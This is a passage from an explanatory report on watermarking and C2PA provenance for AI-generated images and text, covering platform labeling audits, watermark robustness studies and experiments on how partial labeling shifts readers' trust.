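A social platform can destroy the manifest without intending to. Platforms often compress an uploaded picture into a new, smaller file and drop the metadata, which saves bandwidth and protects the uploader's privacy. A checker then finds no manifest. If the platform instead copies the old manifest into the new file, the hash no longer matches and the checker reports the manifest as invalid. The platform would have to sign a new manifest that records the compression and includes the original one to preserve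 the picture's history.

C2PA has a backup for lost manifests. The signer stores a copy online, and a checker finds it by reading a watermark in the picture or by matching the picture's fingerprint against a database. This only helps if the platform does the lookup.

### How a watermark is added and read

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a change of file format that removes the manifest. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's method. An encoder alters the finished picture's pixels in a pattern that people can't see, and a matching decoder later looks for that pattern. OpenAI also uses SynthID. It says the watermark may survive a screenshot but carries less information than a manifest, and that heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable.

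Because the encoder works on finished pictures, a company can use it with any image model. For the same reason, someone running a downloaded model can leave it out. Developers can make that harder by marking the picture while the model generates it. Many image models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, and a developer can hide a pattern in the noise. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) notes that this takes more computing power. But apps built on the model wouldn't need to add their own marks, and bad actors would need much more effort to remove the built-in one.

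A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather in which the next word could just as well be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but the watermark uses a secret key and the last few words instead. Each choice still looks random, but over a long passage someone with the key can test whether the words fit the pattern. The watermark can't be applied where only one word is right, as in a sum or much computer code.

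OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, also works through word choice. In the company's tests, a detector set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts caught 69 percent of marked texts in Spanish but only 42 percent in Romanian. OpenAI then strengthened the mark in the languages where detection was weaker.

### One picture's route to a feed

The ChatGPT image of the flooded street has both a C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark, and both remain if the user downloads the original file. Taking a screenshot removes the manifest, and converting the file to another format can remove it too. Cropping the image in an app that doesn't support C2PA can leave the manifest missing or invalid, and a tight crop can also damage the watermark. An image from another generator might have neither mark, or a kind that few platforms read.

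The platform then has to read the manifest before its own compression removes it. It also has to look for the right kind of metadata, and it needs the decoder to read a watermark. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, found that the device used for the upload can also affect whether a label appears.

A platform that finds a mark may not disclose it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes. Even when a label appears, viewers may not notice it.

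### Fifty image generators

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked whether 50 widely used image generators mark their output as AI-generated. They picked the generators from Google results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and made at least two pictures with each. One prompt asked for a PhD student and the other for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and the two watermarks that had public detectors, and they read each generator's documentation.

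The study reports adequate marking in 19 systems (38 percent) and adequate deepfake labels in four (8 percent). The count of 19 is generous because it includes five systems that marked only some of their pictures. Only those four systems put a visible label on the picture and gave the user no way to remove it. Another five had labels that users could avoid, for example by paying for a subscription. This table breaks down the results by type of system.

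| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Mark in only some pictures | Visible label users can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Apps using another company's model | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apps that don't disclose their model | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The 38 percent figure counts each system once, whether it makes millions of pictures a day or a few hundred. The large companies marked their output far more often than the small apps, so the share of pictures with a mark was probably well above 38 percent. The researchers could also have missed watermarks that companies kept secret, and they may have lost some metadata when saving pictures from systems without a download button.

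Many model pages on Hugging Face have a box where visitors can type a prompt and generate an image. The researchers tried it with five of the most downloaded open models and found no marks on the images, although Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, the companies behind most of these models, had watermarking tools in their code. Neither Hugging Face, which ran the interface, nor the developers, who controlled the models, had made sure that the images were marked.

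Marks can also spread without anyone planning it. Six systems produced an invisible watermark that their providers never mentioned. It came from a free software library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. Leonardo.Ai's own model left no mark, but some pictures Leonardo.Ai made with Black Forest Labs' FLUX carried this watermark. The apps had most likely copied the developers' code and left the watermarking step in. This is further evidence that defaults matter, and it suggests that a few open-weight developers could get marks into many small apps whose owners would never add them.

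### Which companies mark their output now

Coverage among the large companies has grown since that study. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024, added SynthID to them in May 2026, and has since added SynthID to audio. OpenAI warns that coverage of its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service varies, so two images from the same model may carry different marks depending on which service generated them.

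*Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google has marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID. Six months earlier, in November 2025, Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* gave a total of 20 billion items. Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs have also adopted SynthID. These totals don't measure how often anyone reads the marks.

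Meta joined the C2PA steering committee in September 2024 (Linux Foundation, *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee*, 2024). Yet in March 2026, Indicator found that pictures from meta.ai didn't seem to carry Content Credentials. They had an older, unsigned metadata tag instead. By August, InfoQ (2026) listed Meta among the companies applying C2PA metadata, and Meta had introduced its own watermark, Content Seal.

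Midjourney has done less. IPTC had announced that Midjourney would add the same unsigned tag that Meta uses. HaystackID reports that on 2 August 2026 the news site Tech Times could find neither Content Credentials nor a pixel watermark in Midjourney's pictures. Midjourney's *Content Authenticity* now describes an ID tag hidden in each file and a free tool that checks whether the tag points to a real Midjourney image. Midjourney warns that screenshots, edits and most social media sites remove the tag.

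Text is the newest area of AI marking. Anthropic announced its text watermark on 14 August 2026, and both it and OpenAI give the EU's AI Act as their reason for marking text. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and customers who build on its models elsewhere have to switch the watermark on. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but says it did so at launch because it had no lasting way to limit the mark by region. Neither company gives much indication that it would have watermarked text voluntarily. However, OpenAI began marking images two years before the law required it.

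Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that the watermark now covers nearly all available Claude models, including those accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The watermark can become unreliable on six older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic also attaches Content Credentials to image files that Claude creates.

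The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the marking section of its code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with two developers of open-weight models, Black Forest Labs and Mistral. Midjourney, xAI, TikTok and Stability AI are not on the list. But the list is a poor guide to which companies mark their output, because Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their tests that Stability AI watermarked images from its own service and xAI attached metadata.

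### Five platforms, tested twice

In October 2025, Indicator published the first large test of whether platforms label marked AI content after upload. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, platforms that had all promised to label such content. They labeled 169 of the posts, or 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI tools, and TikTok labeled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labeling would improve.

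Labeling had improved somewhat when Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram labeled a larger share than before. IPTC then worked out which marks each platform could read, which explained many of the failures.

| Platform | Share labeled, March 2026 | What it recognized |
|---|---|---|
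| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's marks, but not Google's |
| YouTube | about 50% | Everything from OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| TikTok | about 33% | Nothing from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's own pictures |

The platforms and generators used different formats. Meta put its AI tag in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs in a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn read manifests but not the ordinary tag, and Instagram did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but its software couldn't interpret Google's version of C2PA, which was more complex than OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that every generator attach both kinds of tag.

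Email avoided most of this trouble because receivers all check the same SPF, DKIM and DMARC records. With AI labeling, each company could honestly report that it had adopted a standard, yet a picture with a valid mark still went unlabeled. The March failures should therefore be easy to fix. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" but lacked the will.

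David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, was harsher about the March results, concluding that nobody can take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. Four of the five platforms had improved, which weakens that conclusion somewhat, though the platforms were also preparing for laws that would take effect that August. Instagram's result is the hardest to excuse, because its owner had been on the C2PA steering committee for 18 months and Instagram apparently still wasn't reading C2PA data. In May, TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reported that Instagram would soon support C2PA.

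TikTok moved up to C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. In welcoming it, C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had labeled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, including those that creators labeled themselves. This total doesn't show what share of AI-generated items were labeled. TikTok could have labeled 3 billion and missed 6 billion, which is roughly the proportion Indicator found in March.

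### Checking a picture by hand

A viewer who sees no label can try a detector. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with popular AI tools, including Google, OpenAI and the music generator Suno. Seven companies didn't appear to have one. The testers ran 243 checks on the other six companies' detectors, and only one company's detector recognized all the images made with that company's tool. The results came out ten days after laws in California and the EU began to require detection tools, so some companies may have been late to comply.

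Cropping explains some detection failures. The European Broadcasting Union's overview of detectors, EBU (2026), cites a Reuters test from July in which Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own pictures after they were cropped. EBU staff also saw Google's detector miss an AI image photographed from a screen.

The detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok look for marks left by their own companies' tools. The EBU also tried an Nvidia detector that looks for statistical traces of AI generation instead, so it isn't limited to one company's models. However, it works only on videos. A newspaper picture desk with an unlabeled photograph would have to try the checkers from OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and Midjourney. If all five found nothing, the picture could still have come from an open-weight model, or from one of those companies' tools before the company started marking its output. OpenAI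 and Anthropic give only approved organisations access to their text detectors, so the desk would need permission to check text.

Google has made AI marks easier to check than most companies have. Indicator reported in May 2026 that people can check a picture for a SynthID watermark in the Gemini app, several search tools and Gemini in Chrome. Gemini can also read Content Credentials, including those signed by other companies. But people have to suspect a picture before they check it. Chrome automatically warns visitors about sites without HTTPS, and it has no comparable warning for pictures.

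### Signed pictures on news sites

News publishers could give readers a positive reason to trust a picture by signing it, but IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* shows that these signatures rarely reach readers. IPTC's crawler had collected 6,845 images from websites by 1 July 2026 and found manifests on 15 of them (0.22 percent), up from four in May.

Four of the 15 manifests were on IPTC's own site, and the other 11 were on news sites such as *The Kathmandu Post* and *The Astana Times*. The most common signer was an AI company, OpenAI, with six manifests. IPTC had signed four, Adobe three and Canva two, so none had a camera maker's or news publisher's signature. In the earlier example, the receiver could infer almost nothing about unsigned pictures when 1 percent of genuine ones were signed, and the share on these sites was far below 1 percent.

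Thirteen of the manifests were valid. One had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its picture because the file had changed after signing. IPTC says such mismatches usually occur when a content delivery network recompresses the picture. If a network removes the manifest, the crawler counts the picture as never having had one. The crawl therefore measures what readers receive, and publishers may be signing more pictures than it finds.

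Cameras may help in time. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs photos in its standard camera app, and Google plans to extend signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. Those signatures will still have to stay intact as files pass through the same networks and platforms.

### Why platforms don't behave like mailbox providers

Social platforms could act as gatekeepers for AI marks, as Gmail does for email. A platform can use free software to check a C2PA manifest, much as Gmail checks a DKIM signature. Watermarks are harder to check because the platform needs the decoder, and companies have good reason to restrict it, since an attacker with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a picture until the mark disappeared. OpenAI lets anyone check pictures through its service but limits the number of checks. It reserves higher limits for public-interest work such as fact-checking, and general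 business users can't apply for them. A platform with millions of uploads a day would need a separate agreement with each AI company.

Platforms also gain less from acting than mailbox providers do. Spam makes an inbox worse, and users complain about it. A platform earns money from posts that people watch, whether a camera or an AI model made them. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies mark AI pictures to keep them out of training data, prevent them from polluting the companies' platforms and protect intellectual property. Software can serve these purposes without showing viewers anything. That would explain why eight of the ten companies with their own models attached machine-readable marks and only two added visible labels. It also fits Parsons's remark about platforms that read C2PA data without displaying it.

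None of the five platforms in the Indicator tests is known to penalize a missing mark. They add a label when they find a mark and otherwise show the post as normal. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, and warns against treating all such media as less trustworthy. That advice is sensible while so few genuine pictures carry a signature, but following it leaves the penalty *g* in the threshold model at zero.

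For someone posting an AI video, *g* may be negative, as it was for web crawlers that identified themselves. TikTok lets users choose how much AI-generated content they see, so labeling a video may reduce its reach. The company that made the generator has little to lose if the creator removes the mark, since it did its part by attaching one. It is in a similar position to an email sender who publishes a DMARC record but asks receivers to take no action.

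### Failures by participants and defection by others

The Indicator tests of social platforms provide almost no evidence about defection. In March, every file came from Google, Meta or OpenAI, and Indicator posted it to a platform that had promised to label it. Indicator did not test output from a downloaded model with the watermarking step deleted, or files put through one of the websites that claim to remove SynthID. The detector test also covered established companies. The companies could therefore fix all these failures among themselves.

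The study of 50 generators comes closer to testing open-weight models, and it found marks on only two of the ten systems on Hugging Face. But it used standard settings and made no attempt to avoid marking, so its results show neglect by developers, hosts and small apps, which better defaults could reduce. Google has released SynthID's text watermark as free software for use with models from Hugging Face, so cost is no longer much of an excuse for leaving out a mark. None of these audits covers people who run a model at home and don't want a mark, and Rijsbosch and colleagues expect the number of such people to grow as models get smaller.

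Reading marks more reliably would label many more pictures overall but few more of the fraudulent ones. The hypothetical platform described earlier received 90,000 pictures from hosted services that mark their output and 10,000 unmarked ones from downloaded models. If it matched LinkedIn's March result, it would label 67 percent of the marked pictures, or about 60,000. Reading every mark would raise that to 90,000, so about three quarters of the 40,000 unlabeled pictures are ones whose marks the platform failed to read. But the fraudsters made only 20 of their 200 pictures with hosted services. Reading every mark would raise the number of labeled frauds from about 13 to 20, and the other 180 would still look like ordinary photographs.

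## Experiments on durable marks and on readers

The 180 unlabeled frauds on the invented platform came from downloaded models with marking turned off. If the mark were part of the model, users would have no separate step to turn off. Researchers have built such marks for images and text and tested how well they survive the changes people commonly make to downloaded models. Other experiments have tested what readers conclude when only some AI pictures carry a label.

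### Watermarks trained into image models

Users can leave out a watermark that separate software adds to the finished picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that add the mark during generation, but users can also skip any of these that depend on code outside the model. A mark in the weights is harder to avoid, because the user needs the weights to make a picture.

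*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method of this type. Many image models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a component called the decoder expands into pixels. The researchers first trained an extractor to read a hidden string of bits from a picture, then briefly retrained the decoder so that every picture it produced contained one chosen string. Anyone who downloads the model gets the altered decoder, so the pictures they make are marked automatically.

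*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a later account of the method, gives the string 48 bits. An unmarked picture would match about 24 of them by chance, and a detector that requires at least 41 matches would falsely flag fewer than one in a million unmarked pictures. At that false alarm rate, Fernandez and colleagues could still identify more than 90 percent of marked pictures after cropping them to a tenth of their content.

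Other changes did more damage. *LoRA-Key* (2026) introduced a newer method and tested several watermarks against eight common distortions. Random noise left only 56 percent of Stable Signature's bits correct, about 27 of 48, which is barely better than guessing. The newer method averaged 98 to nearly 100 percent across the distortions, but its developers chose the tests.

These tests changed the pictures but not the model, which people who have the weights can also change. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks, which gives determined attackers another option.

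### Watermarks trained into language models

A text watermark like Anthropic's depends on the random numbers used to choose words, so it disappears when someone runs an open-weight model with their own random numbers. To make a watermark last, the developer has to change the model's preferences instead.

Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) explain in *MarkTune* that this can make the writing worse. An earlier method, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights, and the developer keeps those numbers as a secret key. If σ is the typical size of the numbers and *d* is how many weights they alter, the expected shift in the model's output is at most a constant times σ²*d*. The chance of missing a marked text falls exponentially as *d* grows, at a rate that depends on σ. Stronger detection therefore risks a larger shift. MarkTune reduces this problem by training the model further, rewarding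 detectable text and penalizing departures from good writing.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, alter only the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. They draw up several secret lists of tokens and change the layer so that the subject of the text determines which lists get higher scores. A paraphrase keeps the subject, so it tends to favor the same lists. To check a passage of *T* tokens, the developer runs it through both the marked model and the original and calculates

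score = (1/*T*) × Σ log(*p*ₘ / *p*ₒ),

where *p*ₘ and *p*ₒ are the probabilities that the marked and original models give each token. A token with a probability of 12 percent in the marked model and 10 percent in the original adds log 1.2, or about 0.18, to the sum. Tokens that the marked model makes less likely subtract from it. Over a few hundred tokens, text from the marked model builds up a clearly positive score.

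OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original weights private, because anyone with both the original and the marked weights could work out the mark. It therefore can't be used on the models people have downloaded so far, since their unmarked weights are already public.

### How much detection survives

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether watermarks in a model's weights survive common modifications. Many users compress a model to fit a smaller machine, either by storing the weights less precisely (quantization) or by deleting some of them (pruning). Others train it further for a particular job. The researchers put five watermarks into Meta's language model Llama 2 7B and made each change in turn. They then generated 100 passages of 200 tokens and counted how many the detector flagged. The table gives the lowest and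 highest detection rates among the watermarks they could test.

| Change to the model | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 81–99% |
| Quantization | 76–100% |
| Pruning | 76–100% |
| Short further training on mathematics | 18–87% |
| Five times as much training on mathematics | 12–69% |
| Short further training on general web text | 9–48% |
| Five times as much training on web text | 10–29% |

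The researchers set the detectors to flag 5 percent of unmarked passages by mistake, so a detection rate of 9 or 10 percent is close to useless. The training rows show results for training that could change all the weights. A popular method that changes far fewer weights and takes less computing power usually did less damage. The figures for mathematics overstate how well detection held up, because the test passages were general prose. Detection dropped further when the model wrote about mathematics, the subject it had just been trained on.

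OpenStamp came later and did better in its developers' own tests, which set the false alarm rate at 1 percent. It detected every passage after quantization. After another model paraphrased the text, it detected 91 percent of passages from Llama 2 and 79 percent from Mistral 7B. When Bakshi and colleagues trained the marked Llama model to follow instructions, as companies do to make a chatbot, detection stayed at 100 percent on news-style text but fell to 70 percent on answers to instructions, which are what a chatbot's users would see.

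An outside test, reported in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026), was less encouraging. OpenStamp still caught 86 to 95 percent of passages after the models were compressed, but after a short run of the cheaper kind of training it caught only 29 percent from Llama 2 and 12 percent from Mistral. The test passages were 64 tokens long, compared with 200 in the developers' tests, so the detector had less text to work with. The detector raised no false alarms on 500 unmarked passages from each model.

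Marks might last longer if a model were trained on more marked text. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small, older model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After the model had long further training on mathematics, the detector caught 91 to 96 percent of passages, compared with 66 percent for the usual method. After the same amount of training on web text, the gain was smaller, from 73 percent to between 79 and 84 percent. Training a large modern model this way would be expensive, and nobody knows whether the benefit would carry over.

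Rewriting can also erase watermarks of the type hosted services use. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested a public version of Google's SynthID text watermark on answers to five prompts. The detector caught four of the five originals and none of the paraphrases or summaries. The sample is very small, and the four detected originals scored barely above the threshold, but the result illustrates that open weights aren't the only weak point in text marking.

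Casper and colleagues still list durable watermarks as an unsolved problem and note that researchers have no standard test for comparing them under realistic combinations of changes to a model. The results so far suggest that a hobbyist who compresses a marked model to fit a home computer would probably keep the mark. A company that trains the model to answer customers' questions could lose it without noticing, and a defector could use an older model that never had one. Marks in the weights would therefore add coverage mostly among people who use a model with little or no modification.

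### A valid manifest on an AI picture

Nemecek, He and colleagues showed that a picture's C2PA manifest and its watermark can contradict each other. They generated 500 images, gave each a watermark identifying it as AI-made, and signed the files with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. All 500 manifests were valid, and the detector found every watermark. When the researchers submitted one file to the public Content Credentials checker, it presented the picture as human-edited, with no mention of AI. The checker warned that it didn't recognize the issuer of the researchers' certificate, but that warning was unrelated to the contradiction.

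Both checks worked as designed, but neither takes the other's result into account. The C2PA specification doesn't require signers to declare that AI made a picture, so a manifest can leave this out and still be valid. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, writes more generally that a strong signature may simply seal whatever the author provides, even if it is false.

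Contradictions could also arise by accident. Someone might lightly edit a watermarked AI picture in a program that signs its exports but doesn't look for watermarks. The new manifest would record the edit, and the watermark would still be there.

Comparing the two results solves this problem. Nemecek and colleagues wrote simple rules that flag any file with an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't disclose AI use. The rules classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The researchers used a particularly robust watermark, so the rules would probably miss some contradictions with a weaker one.

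The comparison can't help when the picture has no watermark. If a fraudster makes a picture with an unmarked open-weight model and gets it signed as an edited photograph, its manifest is valid and there is no watermark to contradict it. A newspaper's picture desk therefore shouldn't treat every valid manifest as a sign that a picture is genuine. It would need a manifest in which a camera or news agency it trusts has signed a record of how the picture was taken.

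### What people infer from a missing label

In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found that people became more likely to believe headlines without a warning, as if somebody had checked those and found nothing wrong. They called this the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, convert the results to a scale from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, a warning lowered belief in a headline by 0.032 and raised belief in headlines without one by 0.011. More prominent warnings in a second experiment made both effects larger, and the rise in belief was still about a third the size of the drop.

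Explaining the labeling policy to participants didn't remove the effect, according to the research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Pennycook's team had more success adding a "verified" label to some headlines, which gave people less reason to draw conclusions from a missing warning.

Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

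The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a picture by 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the "Misleading" label had almost exactly the same effect. As a side effect, belief in unlabeled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, or 0.019 on the scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031). This rise was about a fifth as large as the drop for labeled pictures.

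Part of that increase was beneficial because half of the pictures were real. Belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabeled AI pictures. The second figure was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to establish whether the two effects really differed. The participants were also well educated and young, with an average age of 31.

A larger study supports the main finding. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe or share a post with an AI picture, even when its claim was true.

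### Why complete labeling wouldn't remove the side effect

An AI label shows how a picture was made, but readers often want to know whether the post is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, designed an experiment to separate the two questions. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half of the claims were true, and half of the pictures were made by AI. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI picture. In a third group, one in three pictures of each type was mislabeled, so some AI pictures had no label and some real photographs had one.

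People seemed to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false. This explanation fit the results better than the possibility that labels made people think harder about all the posts, which would have improved their judgement overall. With labels present, participants were less likely to believe false claims with AI pictures, but more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. They also became more doubtful of true claims that had labeled AI pictures.

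Better coverage can't correct this. A real photograph of an old flood, captioned as if it happened yesterday, should never get an AI label, however well the system works. Readers who take a missing label as reassurance will trust that post more, much as people mistakenly thought the browser padlock meant a site was honest.

### Experiments where labels changed little

Labels don't always have much effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The researchers told some of the 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. Labels seem to matter more for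 news pictures, perhaps because a picture offered as evidence loses its value if a machine made it up, whereas a reader can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a sample designed to represent UK adults, whereas many earlier studies had relied on volunteers. Half the participants saw a text labeled as AI-generated, and half saw the same text without a label. The label made people think the text was less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. Research reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) similarly found that labels that disclosed only a post's AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it.

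Readers may not remember or believe a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI picture, and varied whether the picture had a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed. Many participants thought the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. People who believed the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the picture was real. The researchers didn't assign those beliefs, so existing distrust of the news may explain some of the difference.

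### When partial labeling could do more harm than good

The experiments on pictures allow a rough calculation. Let *h* be the share of misleading posts that carry a label, *D* the amount by which a label lowers belief in a post, and *S* the amount by which belief rises in a misleading post without one. Labeling lowers total belief in misleading posts if

*hD* > (1 − *h*)*S*, which means *h* > *S* / (*D* + *S*).

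| Source of the estimates | *D* | *S* | Break-even value of *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, all unlabeled pictures | 0.091 | 0.019 | 17% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, unlabeled AI pictures only | 0.091 | 0.011 | 11% |
| Pennycook's first experiment, headlines | 0.032 | 0.011 | 26% |

These are loose estimates. The confidence interval for *S* in the first row alone gives break-even values from 6 to 25 percent.

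A platform could label nearly all AI pictures and still fall below the break-even point. If the invented platform read every mark, it would label 90 percent of its AI pictures but only 20 of the 200 frauds, so *h* would be 10 percent. With the first row's figures, labels would lower total belief in the 20 labeled frauds by 1.8 and raise total belief in the other 180 by 3.4. The average fraud would therefore become more believable, though by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Genuine photographs with false captions would reduce *h* further, because they are misleading posts to which an AI label doesn't apply.

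The calculation treats *S* as fixed, although Pawelczyk and colleagues measured it only with half the AI pictures labeled. *S* probably grows with coverage, since a missing label is more reassuring when labels are common. If it grows in proportion to coverage, from zero with no labels to 0.038 when every AI picture has one, labels would do more good than harm at any level of coverage, provided deceptive AI pictures were labeled as often as harmless ones. But at 90 percent coverage *S* would be 0.034 and the break-even value of *h* would be 27 percent, while fraudsters who avoid marks would keep *h* at 10 percent. On these assumptions, partial labeling backfires when labels reach a much larger share of harmless pictures than of deceptive ones.

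This complicates the case for getting hobbyists to mark their pictures. If they do, a platform that refuses unmarked AI pictures will turn away fewer harmless ones. But readers who take a missing label as a sign of authenticity may be slightly worse off, because they would trust the remaining unlabeled fakes more. Watermarks in the weights could have both effects, since they would mostly mark pictures made by people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

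The sums also leave out posts that aren't misleading. Labeling can help by increasing trust in real photographs, but it can also do harm by reducing trust in true posts with AI illustrations. Belief is also an imperfect measure of harm, since one convincing fraud can harm a victim more than a hundred believed hoaxes about celebrities.

### An experiment that could find the threshold

A better experiment would measure how *S* changes with coverage by showing different groups the same feed with labels on, say, 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100 percent of the AI pictures. The mislabeled group in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues can't be used to isolate the effect of missing labels, because those participants also saw false labels.

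Researchers would also have to vary which pictures lack labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose them at random, as might happen through neglect. Defectors would leave labels off deceptive pictures in particular, so some groups should see feeds where the labels are missing from those pictures. Each feed would need to pair both true and false claims with both real and AI pictures, or the researchers couldn't distinguish justified from misplaced trust.

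The proportion of AI pictures in the feed matters too. The review in the EEG paper describes an experiment in which people read the same human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling them that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Half of the pictures in the German experiment were AI-made, and people might react differently if one in 20 were, or nearly all.

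Some groups could also learn that downloadable models can produce pictures without a mark, and others could see a "camera photo" label on real pictures, like Pennycook's "verified" label. Ideally the experiment would run for several weeks, because people fooled by a few unlabeled fakes may stop finding a missing label reassuring.

All this would take many more participants. With 877 people, Pawelczyk and colleagues could only just distinguish the side effect from zero. Detecting a difference half that size between two levels of coverage would take roughly four times as many people in each group, and the experiment would need at least five groups.

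## How much use and harm comes from open-weight models

On the invented platform, downloaded models made 10 percent of the AI pictures and 90 percent of the fraudulent ones. The real shares determine how much harm a standard can address if only hosted services follow it. Data on use have improved a good deal since 2025, mainly for text. Data on harm are scarcer and mostly concern sexual images.

### Token shares on routing services

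Routing services let developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. They count the tokens each model reads and writes, so their records show how traffic divides between open-weight and closed models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models processed about a third of the tokens on one such service, OpenRouter, by late 2025. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), the share rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in the last full week of November 2026, though Aubakirova and colleagues had thought it had settled at roughly 30 percent. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the open-weight share on a second service, Vercel's AI Gateway, was 56 percent in August.

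These shares are a poor guide to how much of the AI text people read comes from open-weight models. Much of the growth came from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task and resend the same files and instructions each time. Agents accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November, and in October 99 percent of agents' tokens were input. Most of what OpenRouter counts is therefore text that models reread. Customers there also still spend nearly three quarters of their money on closed models.

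OpenRouter's customers may be unusual too, since people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly don't appear in its data. Aubakirova and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenRouter, consider the platform representative. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) chose not to rely on it in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because its user base is limited and its figures are skewed toward models that developers can't get through other services. Still, open-weight models are clearly widely used. In the survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 percent of developers used open models, 71 percent used closed ones and half used both.

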